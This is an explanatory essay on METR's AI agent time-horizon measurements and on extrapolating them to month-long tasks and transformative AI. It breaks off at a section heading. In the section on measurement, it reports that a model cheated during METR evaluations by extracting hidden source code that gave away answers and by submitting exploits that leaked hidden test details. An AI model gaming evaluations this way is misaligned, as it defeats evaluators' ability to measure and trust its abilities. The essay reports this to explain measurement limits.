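# Extrapolating AI agent time horizons to month-long tasks and transformative AI

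## What a time horizon is and how a trend becomes a date

An AI agent here means a language model connected to software tools, so that it can repeatedly run code, read the result and act again. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

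METR, a Berkeley research nonprofit that evaluates the capabilities and potential dangers of AI systems, introduced the time horizon measurement in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the horizon of the best agents had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Forecasters have since extended that trend to tasks of a week, a month or a year, and from there to transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The researcher Richard Ngo had proposed the underlying idea in 2023, when he suggested grading AI systems by how long a human expert would have to work to match them.

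All of these lengths count working time. A work week is 40 hours, a work month 167 hours and a work year 2,000 hours.

### How METR estimates a horizon

Measuring a time horizon requires a set of tasks that range from trivial to hard. Kwa and colleagues used 170. Sixty-six take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours and come from HCAST, a collection of problems in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. One nine-minute HCAST task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to make a program for testing trading strategies thirty times faster. The remaining seven are eight-hour machine learning research problems. METR has since enlarged the set to 228 tasks. A program scores the answer to every task, which is one reason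 so many of the tasks involve programming. Co-author David Rein adds in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that METR worries most about AI skill in these fields and that AI companies put much of their effort into them.

METR then times people doing the tasks. For the longer tasks, these are mostly outside contractors with about five years of relevant experience, who work from the same instructions as the agents. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. Rein defends leaving out failed attempts on the grounds that people fail for reasons that carry little information about the task: they get bored, they happen not to know one crucial tool, or they give up early because METR pays a bonus for success and the next task looks easier. But many people fail on hard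 tasks, and those who finish may be unusually fast. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that their longest tasks take longer than the recorded times, which would make the measured horizons too low. Some tasks have no usable human times, so METR used an expert's estimate instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian (2026), reports that this was done for 29% of the enlarged set.

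Next the agents attempt the tasks, about eight times each in the 2025 paper and six times each in METR's current procedure. The scoring program marks each run as a success or a failure. Success falls as human time rises, and METR fits a logistic curve to that decline, separately for each agent:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit gives h, the agent's 50% time horizon, and β, which sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

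The formula is easier to grasp as odds. With natural logarithms, the odds of success are (h/t) raised to the power β. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and β equals 1, its odds are even on a 16-hour task, 4 to 1 (an 80% chance of success) on a four-hour task, and 1 to 4 (20%) on a 64-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore four hours, taken from the same curve as its 50% horizon. In the real data, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

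An agent that succeeds on half of its attempts at tasks of a given length tends to succeed consistently on some of those tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83% of cases, all of a system's runs on a task had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. If this carries over to longer work, an agent with a 50% horizon of one month would reliably complete some month-long projects and fail at others however often it tried.

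### What the number does not measure

METR computes a time horizon from how long tasks take people and ignores how long the agent runs. When agents succeed at a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would. An agent with a 16-hour horizon may need only a fraction of that time to finish a 16-hour task, and the measurement doesn't show that it could work usefully for 16 hours without a break.

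A long task, in METR's sense, is one whose later steps depend on the earlier ones. An example is debugging a complicated program where each fix exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people (or copies of an agent) could split the work between them.

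A time horizon also doesn't measure the share of jobs an agent can do. An agent with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do a day of anyone's work, partly because the tasks are nearly all technical, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and less clear standards of success. The other reason is that the task times come from METR's contractors, who start each task unfamiliar with the project, like a new hire, and an experienced employee can be far quicker. Kwa and colleagues checked this on a handful of real issues from METR's own code. One took the maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. Overall, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better. The sample is tiny and the issues were short, so the ratio may well be smaller on work that takes days, where learning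 the project takes up less of the total time. Still, "a month of work" in this literature means a month for a capable outsider, and someone who already knows the project could need much less time.

### The trend behind the forecasts

METR plots the horizons of the best models against their release dates. In the 2025 paper, the horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 (released in 2019) to about 110 minutes for o3 (released in 2025), which is nearly twelve doublings in a little over six years. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and got a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the exponential growth is a finding and not a product of the method.

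In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the newer models on the enlarged task set and got a long-run doubling time of 196 days, which still rounds up to seven months. But Rein recalls that the first version of the chart, which contained only models from 2024, had a faster doubling time of four months, and that the seven-month figure appeared once the team added older models. By late 2025 he thought, with low confidence, that the four-month line had been the better guide to new releases. METR's most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information and gives the update's doubling time as 3.6 months and the horizon of recent models as about a work week.

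### From the trend to a date

Turning such a trend into a date takes one line of arithmetic:

wait = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

The number of doublings between the two horizons is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. Suppose the current horizon is 16 hours and the target is a work month, or 167 hours. The ratio is about 10.4, and log₂ of 10.4 is about 3.4, so the horizon has to double about 3.4 times. That would take about 12 months at 3.6 months per doubling, or about 24 months at seven.

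The same sum for a few other cases:

| Current horizon | Target horizon | Doublings | Wait at 3.6 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 hours | work month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 40 hours | work month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 16 hours | work year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 25 months | 49 months |
| 40 hours | work year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |

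This calculation requires four inputs: a target, a starting point, a pace and a shape for the curve. Published forecasts differ mainly because they use different inputs.

The **target** is a task length and a success rate. The 2025 paper used one month at 50%, on the grounds that a month is roughly when new employees begin to be useful. Because 80% horizons are four to six times shorter, requiring 80% success puts the target another 2 to 2.6 doublings away, which adds seven to nine months at the fast pace and 14 to 18 at the slow one. The formula doesn't cover how a target on software tasks relates to transformative AI, which has to be judged separately.

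The example starts from 16 hours, a convenient round number and the level above which METR warned in May 2026 that its existing tasks no longer gave reliable measurements. Starting from the newer figure of a work week brings the fast forecast forward by five months. Errors in the horizon change the dates relatively little because the formula takes the horizon's logarithm. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which announced the trend, noted that a tenfold error in every measured horizon would shift the dates by only about two years at the seven-month pace. At 3.6 months per doubling, the shift is one year.

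The time needed to reach a target horizon is the number of doublings left multiplied by the doubling time, so an error in the doubling time matters more when the target is further away. Kwa and colleagues give an example that starts from the model o1, which has a horizon of 39 minutes. A one-month horizon is eight doublings away, or 4.8 years at the 218-day doubling time they use there. The date would be 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long, but 4.8 years later if the true doubling time were twice as long.

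Analysts can estimate how fast time horizons have grown more firmly than they can estimate the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That factor equals 1.2 doublings, which would take between four and eight months. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the doubling time too.

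Even when the past pace is well known, a forecaster must choose which stretch of the past to project. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, used the formula in reverse to predict the horizon at a given date. The best model measured by then had a horizon of about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and that she raised her median guess to 24 in case the recent pace was faster. By early March METR had put a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and Cotra judged her forecast much too conservative. METR's estimate was very noisy (the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours), but later measurements support her judgment. A five-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months reaches about 50 hours in a year, which is much closer than the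 long-run trend's figure to the work week that METR's November update reportedly found.

The pace of progress depends on the resources that AI companies put in, and many forecasters prefer to model those directly. They usually measure them in effective compute, which is the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the gains in efficiency from better algorithms. If a company trains with twice the computation, and its new algorithms need half as much computation to reach the same performance, its effective compute has risen fourfold. The training computation behind leading language models grew at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and 2025, by the figures Kwa and colleagues cite, and algorithms also improved. A doubling time in months therefore summarizes how fast these inputs grew over some period. Rein was at first "extremely skeptical" of plotting progress against calendar time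 because he expected the decisions of individual companies to obscure any pattern. The regularity surprised him, and he now regards the trend as closer to an economic model, one that could change if spending or the supply of chips stopped growing.

The formula holds only if the doubling time stays constant, so that the horizon follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If each doubling comes faster than the one before, the wait is shorter, and if growth slows, it is longer. Nguyen and Fithian also found that doublings are not equal steps in ability, even within METR's existing tasks. Between about two and 30 minutes of human time, tasks hardly get harder for AI systems, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains and look identical on the chart. Over most of the current range, human time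 and difficulty have a roughly straight-line relation, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why it should continue for tasks longer than the present 30-hour maximum. Between a week and a month, difficulty could again hardly rise, or it could rise unusually steeply.

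## Which horizon and reliability would count as transformative

Forecasters have to judge how long a horizon an agent would need to transform the economy, because METR's measurements don't show this. Their thresholds range from one work month at 50% success to several work years at 80%. Some doubt that any finite horizon would be enough.

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) roughly describes transformative AI (TAI) as a model that would make economic growth about ten times faster, doubling the economy in around four years. An AI could do that by replacing people in a wide range of jobs, if it learned new work about as quickly as they do. Or it could do the hardest parts of science and engineering, so that research speeds up more than tenfold and the resulting technologies raise growth.

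### The one-month target

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo (2023) defined a "t-AGI" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) as a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-hour AGI would beat them at exams, writing short articles and most tasks in white-collar jobs. A one-month AGI would beat them at founding a startup, supervising large projects, writing a new operating system and making scientific discoveries. A one-year AGI would beat them at "basically everything", because people can almost always split longer projects into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole.

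Kwa and colleagues chose one month partly because of Ngo's list. They also thought that an agent able to do a month of work might learn the background to a job as a new hire does, and then handle tasks that require that knowledge. They could not rule out that such a system would be transformative even at 50% reliability, which is much weaker than claiming that it would be.

Both reasons depend on more than METR measures. Ngo's definition covers most cognitive work, while Kwa and colleagues note that they are forecasting a one-month horizon on software tasks, not a one-month AGI. A long horizon on METR's self-contained tasks is also only indirect evidence that an agent could learn a job from colleagues. According to the source that Kwa and colleagues cite, new employees take from a few weeks to more than a year to settle in, so the same argument could support a much longer target.

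Readers of Ngo's post objected that it left out prior learning. One had spent a month or two working out the design of a new kind of lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances) and could then answer questions about it almost instantly, but only because of the concepts built up over that time. Ngo replied that his framework already counts the research itself as a one-month task. Another reader pointed out that becoming a surgeon or learning higher mathematics from scratch takes longer than a year. This seems a real exception to Ngo's one-year ceiling, since nobody can split their own training among several people.

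### Cotra's horizon lengths

Cotra's report also discusses "horizon lengths" of up to several years, but they measure something else. As Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explains in a summary of the report, the effective horizon length is roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a small change to a model makes it better or worse. It describes training, and Cotra used it to estimate the computation that training would need:

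training computation = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model does per "subjective second" (the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in a second), H is the effective horizon length, and K·P^α is the number of horizons that a model with P parameters must train on. If H is a thousand times longer, training takes a thousand times as much computation. Cotra considered values of H from one second to several years plausible and called H her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimates of the training computation ran from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations, depending on H.

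Cotra's argument for a long H was that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years, so training might need equally long episodes to show which of two models learns better. But she also gave reasons why short episodes might be enough. Human feedback can reward early signs of a good long-term result, models can build long arguments out of short steps, and skills learned on short problems may carry over to longer ones. For instance, OpenAI's system for the video game Dota played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, while she estimated that a game lasts around 20 minutes. A model can therefore complete tasks much longer than its effective training horizon, so Cotra's figures can't serve as targets on METR's scale.

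### Targets for automating AI research

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses targets that concern AI research specifically. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines two milestones:

- An **Automated Coder** is an AI for which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the model's exact version, an Automated Coder placed in a present-day company, with 5% of its computing power, would get as much coding done on its own as the human coders would without any AI.
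- A **Superhuman AI Researcher** must also have research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Using 1% of the company's computing power, it must match the taste of a research staff whose every member is as good as the best one. The company would then rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

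The Automated Coder replaced the superhuman coder, a more demanding milestone from AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* that required an AI to work 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

To predict from METR's trend when the Automated Coder will arrive, forecasters have to guess which horizon it corresponds to. In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at AI Futures Project, asked whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would take one of 100 years. His median estimate of the required horizon was three years, until the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut it to one year "due to the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". The cut was a reaction to one model, not a measurement of how horizons relate to automation, so a later model could easily change the estimate again.

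The effect of this choice depends on how fast time horizons grow. The table starts from a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an assumed 80% horizon one-fifth as long, a ratio in the middle of the range METR has measured.

| Target | Doublings left | Wait at 3.6 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work month at 50% | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| Work month at 80% | 4.4 | 16 months | 31 months |
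| Work year at 80% | 8.0 | 29 months | 56 months |
| Three work years at 80% | 9.6 | 34 months | 67 months |
| 100 work years at 80% | 14.6 | 53 months | 102 months |

Kokotajlo's revision from three years to one brings the date forward by about six months at the fast pace and 11 months at the slow one. The range he considered in December spans three years at the fast pace and six years at the slow one.

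The Superhuman AI Researcher has no horizon target. Once the model reaches an Automated Coder, further growth in the horizon no longer drives its results, which then depend mostly on improvement in research taste.

### Whether any finite horizon is enough

Kokotajlo has doubts about a finite target because he thinks a horizon of X naturally means that a company should use the agent for coding tasks much shorter than X and hire a person for tasks much longer. An AI that beats people at coding tasks of every length would then have no finite horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they did not know which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

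A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog thought a ten-year horizon would be plenty. Someone who works for 40 years and spends a quarter of that time on software engineering does ten years of it, so an agent that succeeds at 80% of ten-year tasks can do more than any individual could. This argument works for METR's definition, which concerns success at a task rather than a comparison with hiring. But an Automated Coder has to replace a company's whole staff, and teams build software that would take one person centuries. If Ngo is right that people can almost always split up such projects, agents with a horizon of a few years should be able to split them up too. So the disagreement is partly about definitions and partly about how well large projects divide.

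Lifland and colleagues now prefer a threshold in terms of uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up people's work. Kokotajlo's median estimate is a coding uplift of about 20 when an Automated Coder arrives. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also favors uplift, because time horizon is probably too poorly defined to determine how quickly its own growth accelerates. Uplift is a clearer target, but its current value is much less certain. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study that found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. They also cite an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026 in which employees' estimates of the speedup averaged four times.

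### How reliability changes the target

An agent that fails half the time may be of little use for work where mistakes are expensive. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to convert a 50% horizon into a horizon at any other success rate. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive substance:

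p = 0.5^(t / T50)

Here t is the length of the task and T50 is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's, because doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. Solving for t gives the horizon at success rate p:

T_p = T50 × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about one-seventh of it, and the 99% horizon is about one-seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) shortens the horizon by another factor of ten.

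Ord compared this with METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. His formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and he judged the difference to be within the margin of error. That may be true for this model, but his ratio of about three is below the range of four to six that Kwa and colleagues found across their models. METR's own curve avoids this problem because its slope β differs from model to model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) uses that slope to calculate the 80% horizon.

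The gap between the two formulas widens quickly as the success rate rises. The next table gives the 50% horizon, in working time, that an agent would need to do month-long tasks at these higher rates.

| Success rate on month-long tasks | Ord's formula | METR's curve, β = 1 | METR's curve, β = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 3 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 7 months | 9 months | 16 months |
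| 99% | 6 years | 8 years | 26 years |

Nobody has good data for the bottom row. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the estimate.

Requiring a higher success rate seems to delay when agents reach a given time horizon without changing how fast horizons grow. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 204 days for 80% horizons, almost the same as for 50% horizons. Ord calculates that, at seven months per doubling, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about four years after. At 3.6 months per doubling, those delays would be about half as long.

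Ord took the rough fit as a hint that a long task is a chain of steps, any of which can make the attempt fail, and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. METR's repeated runs of the same tasks are evidence against this. If failures were random, an agent would succeed on some attempts at a task near its horizon and fail on others, but GPT-5 got the same result every time on most such tasks. Ord noted that some tasks may carry more risk per minute than others, and that averaging over them would give a curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens. This would also explain why the measured 80% horizons are shorter than his formula predicts. I think his formula works best as a rule of thumb for the average over many tasks and is a poor guide to any single one.

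An agent with a given 50% horizon is more useful if its failures are concentrated in certain kinds of work, because a company can then learn which kinds to give it and get a success rate far above 50% on those.

### Long horizons without automated research

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, expects very long horizons soon but doesn't think they imply full automation. In Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (spring 2026), he expected that by the end of 2026, agents would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. But he gave only about a 26% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, to the point where firing all the human researchers would slow progress by just 5% or so. He gave 30% to a weaker milestone, at which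 a company would be better off losing all its human researchers than going back to the AI of 2020.

Greenblatt thinks the horizons are so long because an agent can write its own tests for these tasks and keep improving its work until it passes. Mistakes slow the agent down but rarely ruin the project. He tried this on two software projects that he thought would take a person between three and 30 years. He judged that the agents did the equivalent of three to 12 months of useful work, though the code was of low quality. The same setup made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress on an AI research problem, which was to improve something already well optimized. The agents mostly made small adjustments and were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue. These are one person's estimates from a handful of projects that he doesn't identify, but the contrast between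 the two kinds of task is large.

Greenblatt estimated that agents already had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on such tasks at the start of March, when METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. He put the ratio between the two kinds of horizon at around 20 and thought well over 100 was plausible. If his estimate is right, AI had already reached METR's one-month target on the most favorable tasks without transforming the economy. A target therefore needs to specify the kind of task as well as the length and the success rate.

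Greenblatt's forecast also shows that Ord's ratios can be far off. He expected the 90% horizon on these tasks to be only hours or days. A 50% horizon of two work years and a 90% horizon of two eight-hour days are both within his ranges. The first is 250 times the second, whereas Ord's formula gives a factor of about seven.

A long horizon on easily checked tasks isn't enough to automate AI research, because most of that research isn't easy to check. Some of it requires expensive experiments, and some requires judgment about which experiment to run or what the result means. Greenblatt thought agents' judgment was improving considerably more slowly than their general ability and would take at least several years to match the research taste of top experts. Agents that only did the checkable parts would speed a company up moderately until something else limited its progress.

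He is not confident about how much of AI research is checkable, which is the weakest point in the argument for a gap. He says much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so very fast engineers with mediocre taste could still speed it up a lot. Still, the long horizons, along with other evidence of faster progress, led him to almost double his probability of full automation by the end of 2028, from about 15%.

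### What a horizon leaves out

METR's tasks are easier to check than most work, and they differ from it in other ways too. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) warns that many people use time horizons to draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. For a transformative target, the most important things the tasks leave out are prior context, other people and goals that no program can score.

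A maintainer fixing a bug remembers similar bugs, knows the code, and knows whether the organization wants a quick patch or a thorough repair. METR's tasks leave out most of this prior context so that agents and outside contractors can compete on equal terms.

None of the tasks in the 2025 paper involves cooperating or competing with other people. Two of Ngo's examples of month-long work, founding a startup and supervising a large project, consist largely of doing so.

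**Goals that cannot be scored.** Automatic scoring leaves little room for value judgments, and METR reports that agents do substantially worse when someone assesses their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

To test how much such differences matter, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works or whether a single mistake has serious consequences. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks. That suggests the horizon on real work may lag behind the headline horizon by a roughly constant factor, which would delay reaching a target but not prevent it. However, even the messier tasks were scored automatically and involved no other people, so the comparison is weak evidence about work that depends mainly on judgment or on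 other people.

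## Whether horizons of weeks and months can be measured

A forecast also needs a starting point, the horizon of today's best agents. That horizon has become harder to measure as agents have improved, because METR built most of its tasks when the longest measured horizon was about an hour or less. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

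The problem was already visible in early March, when the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A horizon of 5.3 hours is five doublings short of a work month, and a horizon of 66 hours is 1.3 doublings short. If horizons double every 3.6 months, reaching a work month would take 18 months from the low estimate and five from the high one. If they double every seven months, it would take 35 months or nine.

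### Too few long tasks

To estimate an agent's horizon, METR needs both tasks the agent usually passes and tasks it usually fails. In January 2026 METR raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but none takes more than 30 hours. Cotra counted 19 software tasks in the set that take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Because there are so few clear failures among the longest tasks, almost nothing limits how high the fitted horizon can go, so the interval extends much further above the central estimate of 12 hours than below it.

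At horizons this long, a single task can change the result. METR's Joel Becker told the journalist Timothy B. Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved Opus 4.6's estimated horizon from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20 (*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). METR has since lowered its central estimate to 12 hours after correcting a curve-fitting mistake.

In March METR (2026) tested how much other reasonable choices would have changed its results. About 15% of its tasks are public, so a company could in principle have trained a model on them. Leaving these out made little difference to most models' 50% horizons but cut Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to just over seven. Almost all of this nearly five-hour drop came from a few machine learning research problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one that the previous model, Opus 4.5, had always failed. Anthropic told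 METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate because Opus 4.6 is especially good at optimization problems.

Failures on very easy tasks also distort the estimate. METR's logistic curve predicts that a strong agent will almost never fail at a task that takes a person a few seconds, but agents occasionally do. Fitting those failures flattens the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had only improved. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Across the reasonable alternatives to METR's curve, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5. This variation is small compared with the confidence interval, and METR considers the choice of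 tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

### Uncertain human times

METR's confidence intervals account for the choice of tasks but not for error in the human time assigned to each task. METR estimates that about 80% of successful human attempts take within a factor of three of the task's true length, and that about 80% of the expert estimates used when no human time was measured are within a factor of four. Long tasks rely on these expert estimates more often than short ones.

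This noise probably makes the longest tasks look longer than they are. In a set with few long tasks, a task recorded at 25 hours will often be a shorter one whose recorded time came out too high. To correct for this, METR first capped every task at eight hours, which lowered the horizons of recent models by only 10 to 15%. It then added artificial noise to the human times, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated backward to zero noise. This suggested that removing the noise would lower the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

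METR leaves out failed human attempts, which biases the horizons in the other direction. ErnestScribbler found that including them raises horizons by 28 to 47%, a change about as large as METR's 30% correction. Each is roughly half a doubling, or about two months at the fast pace, so neither alone would change a forecast much.

Cheating poses a different problem. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and caught it cheating more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent setup. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. The measured horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts. Longer tasks may well make this worse, because they give an agent more opportunities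 to find a flaw in the scoring.

### METR's November 2026 update

By November METR had added tasks that should take people far longer than any in the earlier set. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra reportedly reach a horizon of about a work week on these tasks, and the horizon has been doubling every 3.6 months. Six months after METR's 16-hour warning, there was no sign that growth had slowed.

The work week is the best starting point now available, but the human times behind it are less solid than those behind the earlier readings. Faisal reports that the times for the new task set are mostly estimates, whereas METR had measured times for about 70% of the old set. The title of the update by Kinniment and colleagues describes AI capabilities as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

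METR also added tasks that require judgment and that no program can score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers reviewed these and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

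METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations and newer ones, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". But a doubling time can't be calculated from these verbal ratings, and METR has only a few tasks of this kind. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish. He told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify" than ones a program can check. METR's 3.6-month doubling time therefore applies to work that is easy to check, and no comparable figure exists for the judgment that automated AI research would need.

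### What it would cost to time people

One remedy is to pay people to do month-long tasks and time them. Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, since METR pays a minimum of $50 an hour. A useful set would need many attempts. Twenty month-long tasks, each attempted by three people, would take 60 work months, or about 10,000 hours. At $100 an hour, a plausible rate for experienced engineers, this would cost about $1 million. METR uses only successful attempts, so if a third of people failed after working the full month, getting 60 usable times would take 90 attempts and cost about $1.5 million.

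An AI company could easily pay this. Finding the people would be harder. Lee points out that many experienced programmers would have to quit their jobs to take part. They would also have to work without AI agents for a month, so that the result measures how long the task takes a human alone. METR's study of coding uplift has already run into reluctance to work without AI.

Ten people working at once would take half a year to complete 60 work months. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the best agents' horizons would more than triple while METR was still timing people. METR would therefore have to choose tasks well beyond the horizon of current agents and know that people could finish them.

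Dividing the tasks would make this quicker. Cotra observes that a month-long software project, unlike a one-hour bug fix, usually splits into parts that different people can do at the same time. METR could time the parts separately and add them up, but the total would leave out the work of planning the division and fitting the parts together, which can be substantial. Cotra guesses that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for people who don't know the whole project might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring how long a large team needs instead, which would avoid the problem but measure something different from what METR's chart shows.

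### Expert estimates

The cheapest substitute for timing people is to ask experts how long a task would take, as METR did for its November tasks. A single estimate is poor, but a horizon based on many estimates can be more accurate, because the errors partly cancel if they are independent. With the noise METR found in March, the average error across 20 estimated tasks would probably be under about 35%. Timing three people on each task would reduce that to about 14%. This would improve the horizon estimate by at most a third of a doubling, which makes it hard to justify spending $1 million and taking half a year.

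But adding more estimates doesn't help if experts consistently underestimate or overestimate long projects. METR could measure the accuracy of its estimates only on tasks that people had also completed, and in March the longest of these took 30 hours at most. Nobody knows whether the same experts are as accurate about a month of work. A sensible compromise might be to time three people on each of five month-long tasks, for about $250,000, and use the results to correct the estimates for the other tasks.

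### Horizons inferred from other benchmarks

Another substitute doesn't require data on how long tasks take humans when estimating a new model's horizon. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Some forecasters work out how index scores relate to measured horizons, using models that have both, and then convert newer models' scores into horizons.

The author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) uses this conversion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to estimate that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. METR's 50% horizons have been four to six times longer than its 80% horizons, so his estimate implies a 50% horizon of roughly 110 to 160 hours. METR's figure nearly three months later was about 40 hours. If that is a 50% horizon, like METR's other headline figures, the two methods are between 1.4 and 2 doublings apart.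 Naam's estimate implies that AI reached, or nearly reached, the one-month target before METR had measured a horizon above a week.

There are two reasons to trust METR's figure more. First, the conversion is based on models whose horizons METR could measure, so above 16 hours it assumes the earlier relation continues. Second, the index mixes software with other skills. Epoch's Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but that Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software benchmarks alone. Converting the overall scores would give GPT-6 Astra the longer software horizon, although it scored lower on software.

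### Coding projects that take people weeks

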